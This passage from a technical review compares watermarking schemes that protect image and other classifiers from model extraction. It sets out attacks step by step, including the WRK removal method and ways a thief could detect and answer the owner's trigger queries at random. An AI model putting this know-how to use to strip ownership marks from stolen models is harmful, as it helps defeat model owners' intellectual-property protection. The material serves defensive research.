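3. The owner shows the trigger images to the practice surrogate and calculates its cross-entropy loss, L_WM, on the secret labels.
4. The owner works out how a small change in θ would have changed that loss, and updates θ accordingly.

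The last step is possible because the surrogate's new weights depend on the source model's answers. If L_KD is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answers and λ is the size of the step, the surrogate's update is

φ ← φ − λ · ∂L_KD/∂φ

The chain rule then gives the effect of the source model's weights on the watermark in the copy:

∂L_WM/∂θ = (∂L_WM/∂φ) · (∂φ/∂θ)

The owner updates the source model by

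θ ← θ − η · ( ∂L_WM/∂θ + β · ∂L_task/∂θ )

Here η is the learning rate and L_task is the source model's ordinary classification loss. The weight β, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100, protects accuracy on the task.

The source model receives no trigger images in this cycle. L_WM falls only if training the surrogate on the source model's outputs for ordinary images also makes it recognise the triggers.

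A copy with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives an image the score a·x₁ + b·x₂, with a = 1 and b = 0. An ordinary image has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2, and the trigger has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The copy scores the ordinary image 1 and the trigger 0. If the source model also outputs 1 for the ordinary image, training on that image leaves the copy's weights unchanged, so its score for the trigger stays at 0.

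If the source model outputs 1.4, one step of size 0.5 on half the squared error raises b to 0.04, which also raises the trigger's score. Each extra unit in the source model's output would raise that score by 0.1. T2S calculates this sensitivity for every weight in a real network and uses it to adjust the outputs, while the task loss limits how far they drift.

An earlier scheme, SSW, also rehearses extraction. T2S keeps the trigger set fixed, but in SSW the owner uses the practice surrogate to adjust the trigger images and then trains the source model on the new ones. Adjusted triggers can start to produce the watermark labels in independently trained networks too, so the owner also needs unwatermarked networks to check against.

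By default, Mei and colleagues use 500 triggers made from images of one class, such as trucks. They add a pattern that makes an unwatermarked network more confident in the label "truck", then label the images "frog". On CIFAR-10, unwatermarked networks gave the secret label on only 0.32% of these images. This is a clear advantage over MAT, and it arises because the pattern pushes unwatermarked networks toward the true class.

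### What the rehearsal costs and gains

Differentiating the surrogate's update means taking the gradient of a gradient, which needs a lot of memory. On a graphics card with 24 GB, one rehearsal epoch for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 took 425 seconds and 4.9 GB with batches of 100. Batches of 1,000 cut the time to 137 seconds but used 17.6 GB. To limit the time, Mei and colleagues rehearse for only one to three epochs, which takes about 7 to 21 minutes at the smaller batch size. The owner also has to train the second network beforehand. When Mei and colleagues rehearsed from random weights, the source model reached only 36.47% accuracy after 30 epochs.

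T2S was tested against soft-label and hard-label extraction, with 50,000 queries taken from the owner's training images. The source models were 18-layer residual networks on the two CIFAR datasets and MobileViT, a small network that combines convolutions and transformer layers, on TinyImageNet. Each cell gives watermark success in the surrogate after soft-label extraction, then after hard-label extraction.

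| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, text overlay | 1.20% / 0.00% | 34.69% / 0.00% | 1.07% / 0.00% |
| Entangled | 15.00% / 0.60% | 50.76% / 3.62% | 43.76% / 10.37% |
| SSW, trained from scratch | 89.60% / 72.40% | 92.73% / 34.75% | 89.28% / 88.02% |
| T2S | 99.87% / 97.56% | 95.42% / 68.68% | 93.93% / 90.40% |

T2S lowered the source model's test accuracy by about half a point on CIFAR-10, from 90.05% to 89.54%, and by less on the other two datasets. The entangled source models were about as accurate. Before the theft, they gave the secret label for every trigger sample, whereas the CIFAR-10 source model in the original experiments and in Kim and colleagues' rerun did so for only about a quarter. Fully embedding the entangled watermark did not help it pass to the surrogate.

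Rehearsal accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the survival rates after soft-label extraction on CIFAR-10 were 3.73% for the default triggers, 52.33% for triggers from an unrelated dataset and 31.30% for blended images. Rehearsal raised all three rates above 94%.

The practice theft closely resembles the thefts in the table, since it uses the owner's training images and the source model's architecture. Much of the watermark also survived other thefts. Transformer surrogates kept 80.53% and 85.20% of it on CIFAR-10, and queries from other image datasets left it almost intact. The weakest CIFAR-10 result was 73.87%, with a spread of about 19 points between runs, when the thief also had true labels and trained a MobileNetV2 network. Mei and colleagues did not compare T2S with the smoothed or margin schemes. They report some tests of removal after extraction, a kind of attack that the next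 section covers.

### MEA-Defender

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes each trigger from two ordinary images of different classes, for example by pasting a cropped car onto a picture of an aeroplane and labelling the result "bird". One term in the training loss pulls the network's output for this picture towards its outputs for cars and aeroplanes, while another keeps "bird" as the answer. A third trains the network to give one of the true classes for other ways of combining a car and an aeroplane, which makes the watermark harder to find. After soft-label extraction with a standard distillation attack, the CIFAR-10 surrogate gave the secret label on 84.40% of triggers, and the average over several attacks and five datasets was about 83%. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark does not survive hard-label extraction.

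Other groups got lower scores for this scheme. Xu and colleagues measured 61.80% on CIFAR-10 after soft-label extraction and 40.80% after hard-label extraction, though the second score is better than the scheme's designers expected. Mei and colleagues could not reproduce most of the published scores with the released code, and left the scheme out of their comparison. They also object that the scheme's paper gives both 84.40% and 71.05% for CIFAR-10 under the same conditions. Those two figures come from different networks, but Lv and colleagues also report 76.20% for what appears to be the network that scored 84.40%.

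### Whether the older ranking held

In Kim and colleagues' three-way comparison, the margin scheme kept the most secret labels after soft-label and hard-label extraction, followed by the entangled scheme and then the smoothed one. No later group in these papers repeated that comparison with all three schemes. Li and colleagues confirm that the margin scheme beats the smoothed scheme with residual networks and VGG11, although the margin scheme did much worse on CIFAR-100 than in Kim and colleagues' test. Neither scheme worked with the transformer. The smoothed source model reached only 17.61% test accuracy, so its 10% accuracy on the triggers is probably chance.

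The order of the margin and entangled schemes is less certain. The table compares their scores after soft-label extraction.

| Tested by | Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Margin | 82.00% | 70.67% |
| Li and colleagues | Margin | 46% | 11% |
| Kim and colleagues | Entangled | 51.01% | 30.90% |
| Xu and colleagues | Entangled | 39.90% | 22.00% |
| Mei and colleagues | Entangled | 15.00% | 50.76% |

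On CIFAR-100, each rerun of the entangled scheme scored higher than the rerun of the margin scheme. The reruns differed in the thieves' images and in the networks, so they do not reverse the ranking, but the margin scheme's lead on this dataset now depends on its designers' own experiment.

Some results that seem to confirm earlier ones are not independent. The average scores for the three older schemes in Pautov and colleagues' comparison match Kim and colleagues' to the last digit, so they were almost certainly copied. Lv and colleagues list 25.74% and 18.74% for the entangled source model and surrogate, the same averages that Jia and colleagues published. Lv and colleagues' only new figure for that scheme is 3.37%, for a surrogate with a different architecture, GoogLeNet.

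The ranking by task accuracy differed between studies. Kim and colleagues found the margin scheme the most accurate of the three on CIFAR-10, but Li and colleagues found it 7.3 points less accurate than the smoothed scheme. Ngo and colleagues tested five schemes with 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and found the entangled one the least accurate and the smoothed one about as accurate as the plain watermark. Li and colleagues' smoothed network was slightly more accurate than their plain one, which may mean that they embedded its watermark only weakly.

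### Larger images and other kinds of data

Most of these experiments use images of 32 × 32 pixels, while TinyImageNet's images are 64 pixels wide. Li and colleagues' ImageNet test has a thousand classes, but it may also have used 32 × 32 images, because an appendix calls the dataset ImageNet32, a version shrunk to that size.

Xu and colleagues used more ordinary photographs, testing 50-layer residual networks on the Caltech-256 and CUB-200 datasets. After soft-label extraction, the entangled watermark succeeded on 1.60% of triggers for the everyday objects in Caltech-256 and 50.40% for the birds in CUB-200. MEA-Defender succeeded on 41.60% and 69.40%, respectively. Results on one set of large photographs are therefore a poor guide to results on another.

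Of the newer schemes, only MEA-Defender was tested by its designers, Lv and colleagues, on data other than images. On a news-classification task with a small recurrent network, the surrogate kept 72.78% of the watermark, and on short speech recordings it kept 68.27%. Lv and colleagues also marked image encoders, which learn from unlabelled pictures and output a representation instead of a class. The surrogate encoders kept between 71.19% and 93.29% of the watermark.

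## Removing a watermark after the theft, and a class-level watermark in reply

Most extraction tests end once the thief has trained the surrogate, but a real thief has its weights and can prune it, fine-tune it or replace its layers before selling its answers. Researchers have mostly studied theft and erasure separately. *SEW* tests erasure but not extraction. *Neural Dehydration* (2023), a removal attack tested on ten schemes including the entangled one, starts from the owner's network rather than a surrogate.

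Xiao and colleagues combine model extraction with watermark removal. The thief extracts a surrogate through the API, tries to erase the watermark with a small set of labelled images, and then opens a rival service. The owner runs the usual black-box check on that service.

### Why entanglement should block erasure

The linear example used to introduce entanglement also shows why erasing an entangled watermark should damage the stolen model's ordinary answers. If b = 0 in all ordinary inputs, a thief who holds the model 2a + 5b can delete the second coefficient. The trigger (a = 0, b = 1) then gives 0 instead of 5, and no ordinary answer changes. If a and b are always equal in ordinary inputs, the surrogate is 3.5a + 3.5b, and deleting the second coefficient still makes the trigger give 0 but also halves every ordinary answer.

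Xiao and colleagues measure the overlap in a real network. At each layer, they average the representations of the watermark images and those of ordinary images, then compute the cosine similarity between the two averages. The lowest absolute value over all layers is the network's representation entanglement, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (aligned). In their tests of three watermarks and four backdoors, the share of a backdoor that reached the surrogate fell sharply once entanglement dropped below 0.3.

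They also present a theorem linking entanglement to erasure. If the gradients of the network's outputs on watermark images and ordinary images overlap, a weight change that alters its outputs on the watermark images tends to alter those on ordinary images too. For simple feed-forward networks, the theorem gives this overlap a lower bound proportional to the entanglement.

The proof has a gap, because one step assumes that the product of two backward signals, one from a watermark image and one from an ordinary image, is never negative. This holds when the two images are the same, but different images can give signals of opposite sign, such as 1 and −1, whose product is negative. The theorem is better treated as a rule of thumb. Some of the experiments are consistent with it. Fine-pruning left 99.99% of the entangled watermark in a CIFAR-10 source model and 80% of the margin-based one, which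 was less entangled.

### How WRK gets round it

The linear surrogate also has a weakness, because any two coefficients that add up to 7 give the same answers on ordinary inputs. The model 7a therefore performs the task just as well, but answers 0 at the trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary inputs will not lead the thief to 7a, because both models fit those inputs equally well, so the thief needs an input where a and b differ.

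Suppose the thief adds the input a = 1, b = 2 and gives it an arbitrary answer y. Fitting both this input and the ordinary ones requires a second coefficient of y − 7, which is also the new answer at the trigger. The owner's 3.5 survives only if y is 10.5. For any other y, the thief overwrites the watermark without knowing the trigger.

Xiao and colleagues' attack, WRK (short for "watermark removal attack"), applies this idea to images:

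1. The thief takes some of the labelled images and changes every pixel by one large step of the fast gradient sign method.
2. The thief gives each altered image a random label.
3. The thief resets the surrogate's final layer and fine-tunes the whole network on the clean and altered images together.

The fine-tuning loss is

loss = cross-entropy + α · ⟨θ, θ_old⟩

where θ holds the final layer's new weights, θ_old its weights before the reset, and ⟨θ, θ_old⟩ is the sum of their products, weight by weight. Minimising this term pushes the new layer away from the old one. Xiao and colleagues took it from an earlier backdoor-removal method, feature shift tuning (FST).

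Owners usually make watermarks by giving an ordinary picture and its marked version different labels, as in the entangled scheme, so a decision boundary must run between them. WRK uses its altered images to scramble the labels in the region beyond the ordinary pictures, where such boundaries lie. Adversarial training changes its images less and keeps their true labels, so it moves the boundaries much less.

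The size of the alteration is unclear. The description of the set-up gives a step of about 1.5 on normalised pixel values, roughly a third of the full brightness range under the usual CIFAR-10 settings. A later test of the settings gives the same results for a step of 0.03, or about two brightness levels. That test also lists values of α that would suit the step size, so the two symbols are probably swapped. Anyone who rebuilds the attack should check the published code.

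### What WRK removed

The tests covered the entangled scheme, the margin scheme, MEA-Defender and Blend, a backdoor that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Xiao and colleagues call the parameter-smoothed scheme weakly entangled and vulnerable to earlier removal methods, but they report no experiment on it.

The thief extracted 18-layer residual networks with 25,000 queries, using two methods that choose queries in rounds, ActiveThief and the group's own MExMI. To erase the watermark, the thief had 2,500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 5% of the training set. The table gives each surrogate's test accuracy, then its watermark success. SEAM, an older method, makes a network forget by training it on wrong labels, then restores its performance on the task with clean images.

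| Surrogate of | No erasure | Fine-pruning | SEAM | FST | WRK | Watermark success, unwatermarked network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 89.15% / 99.65% | 87.75% / 81.67% | 88.57% / 10.23% | 87.25% / 5.31% | 88.51% / 5.88% | 17.53% |
| MEA-Defender | 82.15% / 99.20% | 83.05% / 62.10% | 80.15% / 35.54% | 79.79% / 5.20% | 81.35% / 4.76% | 0.96% |
| Blend | 89.97% / 39.44% | 88.17% / 41.53% | 88.32% / 5.45% | 87.79% / 14.15% | 88.75% / 2.81% | 1.53% |
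| Margin | 71.32% / 10.00% | 74.35% / 0.00% | 70.59% / 4.00% | 69.80% / 4.00% | 71.11% / 2.00% | 10.00% |

The entangled watermark transferred almost completely to the surrogate, a far better result than in any earlier test of the scheme. WRK then reduced the watermark's success rate to 5.88%, below that of an unwatermarked network, and lowered the surrogate's accuracy by only 0.64 points.

After erasure, the surrogate still gave MEA-Defender's secret label on 4.76% of triggers, about five times the 0.96% rate of unwatermarked networks. If the answers to different triggers are independent, about 200 queries would be enough to distinguish the two rates at the 95% level. Xiao and colleagues write that WRK pushes every watermark below the unwatermarked rate, but this is not true of MEA-Defender or Blend.

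The headline figure, a drop of at least 88.79% across existing watermarks, also needs qualification. It matches the fall from 94.79% to 6.00% for the Composite backdoor, which nobody proposed as a watermark. It also comes from erasing the source model directly, so it applies to a thief who copied the weights. On Imagenette source models, MEA-Defender's success rate fell by only about 76 points, because it started at 79.54%.

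The claim that eight earlier methods fail against entangled watermarks holds better for source models than for surrogates. FST alone reduced the watermark to 5.31% on the entangled surrogate and 5.20% on the MEA-Defender surrogate, so a thief who knew only this older method could have removed the entangled watermark. WRK's advantage on these surrogates was about 1.3 to 1.6 points of test accuracy.

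Xiao and colleagues also ran each half of WRK separately on the source models. For the entangled scheme, the altered images alone reduced watermark success to 12.30% and the shifted final layer alone to 23.55%. For MEA-Defender the figures were 72.15% and 6.78%, so shifting the final layer accounted for nearly all of the removal. The explanation based on decision boundaries therefore fits the entangled scheme but does little to explain why MEA-Defender failed.

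### What the test says about the margin scheme

The margin-based watermark had fallen to 10% in the surrogate before any erasure, the same as in an unwatermarked network. WRK had nothing to remove, so this experiment does not show how well a margin-based watermark that survived extraction would resist WRK.

The source model was also weaker than in Kim and colleagues' experiments, with 73.77% test accuracy against 87.81%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to a conflict between the scheme and data augmentation (training on randomly shifted or flipped copies of the images). They used 10 trigger images where Kim and colleagues used 100, so one image changes the trigger-set accuracy of a single run by 10 percentage points and the average over five runs by 2.

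The result on copied weights is clearer. WRK reduced the margin watermark in the source model from 100% to 4% and raised test accuracy to 82.50%, because its fine-tuning reintroduced augmentation. In Kim and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning had removed much less of the watermark.

### A watermark made of a whole class

If the weak point is the boundary between a picture and its altered version, an owner can use only unaltered pictures. In the class-feature watermark proposed by Xiao and colleagues, the owner collects unaltered pictures of things outside the classifier's task and trains the network to treat them as one class. For CIFAR-10, they took 150 pictures from ten CIFAR-100 categories that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10. The class is artificial, since things like lamps and mushrooms have only the owner's label in common. In the experiments the secret label is one of the existing ten,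 so the network apparently gains no extra output.

Training has two stages. The owner first trains the network on the ordinary data and the synthetic class together, then fine-tunes it on

loss = L_Cri − λ₁ · L_RepS + λ₂ · L_CD²

L_Cri keeps the model's answers on ordinary images close to those of the first stage and preserves the secret label on the watermark images. L_RepS is the cosine similarity between the average representations of the two groups of images, summed over the later layers. Raising it entangles the watermark with the task, as the soft nearest neighbour loss does in the entangled scheme.

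L_CD² is meant to keep the watermark images close together after a theft. Extraction distorts a network's representations mostly along the directions in which ordinary images vary. Suppose two watermark images differ by 4 along one axis and by 2 along another, and ordinary images vary only along the second. A theft that stretches the second axis threefold increases the difference there from 2 to 6. If the owner first reduces that difference to 0.1, the same theft increases it only to 0.3. L_CD² averages the differences along the directions in which ordinary images vary, over all pairs of watermark images, and ignores the other directions.

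On CIFAR-10, when the source model was trained with neither L_RepS nor L_CD², its surrogates gave the secret label on 57.33% of the watermark images. L_RepS alone raised this to 92.00%, and L_CD² alone to 68.67%. Both together gave 91.33%, so adding L_CD² to L_RepS did not help the label survive extraction, though it did group the images' representations about three times more tightly.

### Checking ownership by clustering

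Xiao and colleagues noticed that erasure can change the labels a model gives watermark images while the images stay clustered inside the model. In one test, WRK cut the share of these images given the secret label from 100% to 19.60%, but they still formed a tight cluster in the last hidden layer. An owner with access to that layer can look for the cluster directly.

If the API returns only labels, the owner counts both the secret label and the "deformation label", to which erasure tends to push the images. To predict the deformation label, the owner finds the direction in which each class's ordinary images vary most, then picks the class whose direction is most nearly opposite to that of the secret label's class. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, images shifted from label 0 to label 3.

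The owner has to fix both labels before seeing the suspect's answers. Otherwise the owner could pick whichever label happened to be common, and the count would be high even for models that were not stolen. Xiao and colleagues also require a statistical similarity score of at least 0.98 out of 1 between the outside pictures and the ordinary ones, because pictures that were too unfamiliar caused false alarms. Their statistical test starts by assuming that the model carries the watermark. An accuser should start from the opposite assumption, so that weak evidence favours the suspect.

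### Results after extraction and erasure

Xiao and colleagues tested the class-feature watermark on three image datasets, an encyclopaedia text dataset (DBPedia) and a dataset of spoken words. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups. In the third and fourth columns, the first figure was measured after extraction with MExMI and the second after extraction with ActiveThief.

| Dataset | Accuracy cost to the owner | Two-label share after extraction | Two-label share after extraction and WRK | Secret label alone after both | Two-label share, unwatermarked network |
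|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 points | 94.00% / 88.00% | 79.33% / 74.67% | 65.60% | 12.00% |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.35 points | 85.33% / 81.33% | 70.67% / 64.67% | 56.00% | 6.67% |
| Imagenette | 2.70 points | 86.67% / 83.33% | 76.67% / 73.33% | 61.33% | 11.35% |
| DBPedia | 0.14 points | 97.33% / 94.32% | 88.72% / 80.64% | 73.45% | 15.39% |
| Speech Commands | 0.34 points | 95.00% / 94.00% | 82.12% / 79.35% | 70.12% | 8.66% |

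The abstract claims at least 70.15% watermark success after extraction and WRK combined. That figure is the two-label share, but the CIFAR-20 surrogate extracted with ActiveThief scored 64.67% even on this measure. The share for the secret label alone ranged from 56.00% to 73.45%. This would matter little to an owner, because 64.67% is almost ten times the score of an unwatermarked network.

After WRK, the older schemes still scored low on the same two-label count, with 22.34% for the entangled surrogate and 15.52% for MEA-Defender. Neural Cleanse and a later trigger-reconstruction method, BTI-DBF, damaged the new watermark more than WRK did, each leaving 72.67% in the CIFAR-10 surrogate, compared with 79.33% for WRK.

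The thief's queries may explain how 57% of the watermark survived without either extra loss term. The thief had only 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and sent 25,000 queries, so at least nine in ten distinct queries were ImageNet pictures. Lee and colleagues' results suggested that out-of-domain watermarks pass to surrogates more easily when the thief queries with unfamiliar pictures.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested plain out-of-domain triggers on ordinary neural networks and on classifiers that represent each class as one very long vector. After hard-label extraction, in which a new model is trained on the victim's predicted labels, trigger matches fell to chance on all four datasets. Those triggers had no entanglement term, so the result does not refute the class-feature watermark, but a thief who queries only with in-domain pictures would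 be a harder test than the one Xiao and colleagues ran.

### A thief who knows the design

Xiao and colleagues published the scheme in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026 and released their code. They did not test it against a thief who knows that the watermark is a class of outside pictures, and no independent group appears to have reproduced their results yet.

Such a thief could adapt WRK by replacing the altered images with unaltered pictures from many outside categories, each with a random label. The thief already has such pictures from the extraction. Fine-tuning on them would train the surrogate to scatter unfamiliar pictures across labels, as an innocent network is expected to do in the owner's test. Because of the entanglement terms, this might reduce task accuracy, but only an experiment could show by how much.

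The thief could also look for the secret class while querying. An unwatermarked CIFAR-10 network tends to spread pictures of lamps over several labels, while the watermarked one gives them all the same label. Some categories outside CIFAR-10 would look suspicious even without a watermark (most buses will be labelled as trucks), but the thief can, without losing much, discard the answers for every category that looks too consistent.

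In the closest test that Xiao and colleagues ran, the thief added a second watermark to the model. The owner's two-label share in the surrogate stayed at 92.70% or above. However, this thief was trying to confuse a judge and did not try to break up the owner's class.

An attacker can also avoid copying the watermark in the first place. Luan, Tan and colleagues describe such an attack in *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self Supervised Learning*. It first learns general image features without labels, then chooses queries that spread evenly over that feature space. Watermark patterns are outliers in this space, so the surrogate learns the task without them. They report that the method removes watermarks across several datasets with fewer queries than earlier attacks. It is unclear whether it would work on a watermark made of natural pictures, which have no pattern that would stand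 out.

### Filtering out the owner's queries

The thief can also leave the watermark in place and return random labels for suspected trigger images, as in Lee and colleagues' tests. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) describes a detector for such images, which the thief builds from the stolen model with little compute. Trigger images from outside the model's task seem easy for it to detect.

Xiao and colleagues tried two standard anomaly detectors on the CIFAR-10 network's last hidden layer, and the better one reached an AUC of 0.66. The AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random watermark picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a thief who uses this detector to catch half the watermark pictures and answer them at random would also give random answers to about 28% of ordinary pictures.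 The two-label share would fall from 79% to about 50%, still four times the unwatermarked rate.

But that test favours the owner, because this network was trained to represent the watermark pictures more like ordinary ones in its layers. A detector that works on the raw pictures would not have this handicap. *WAFFLE* (2020), which watermarks models that many parties train jointly, found that a thief with good in-domain data could evade verification by training a detector on that data and a set of outside pictures.

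How well filtering works also depends on the images. *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (2023) reports that an energy-based detector had an AUC of about 0.81 against the paper's out-of-domain triggers on CIFAR-10, but close to 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. CIFAR-100 images have the same size and style as CIFAR-10's, so they should be harder to detect than abstract paintings.

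An owner can avoid the problem by checking with ordinary pictures, which leaves no odd pictures to filter. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) add a small secret code to the network's class scores, with a different version for each class. Averaging a suspect network's scores over many ordinary pictures of each class recovers the code. On CIFAR-100, they detected it in every surrogate trained on those scores.

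Their removal tests are weaker evidence of entanglement. Erasing the code lowered the stolen model's accuracy, but the same procedures also lowered the accuracy of unwatermarked networks, so the loss did not come from any tie between the code and the task. The check also needs the suspect model's full scores or probabilities, which a thief can withhold by returning only the top class.
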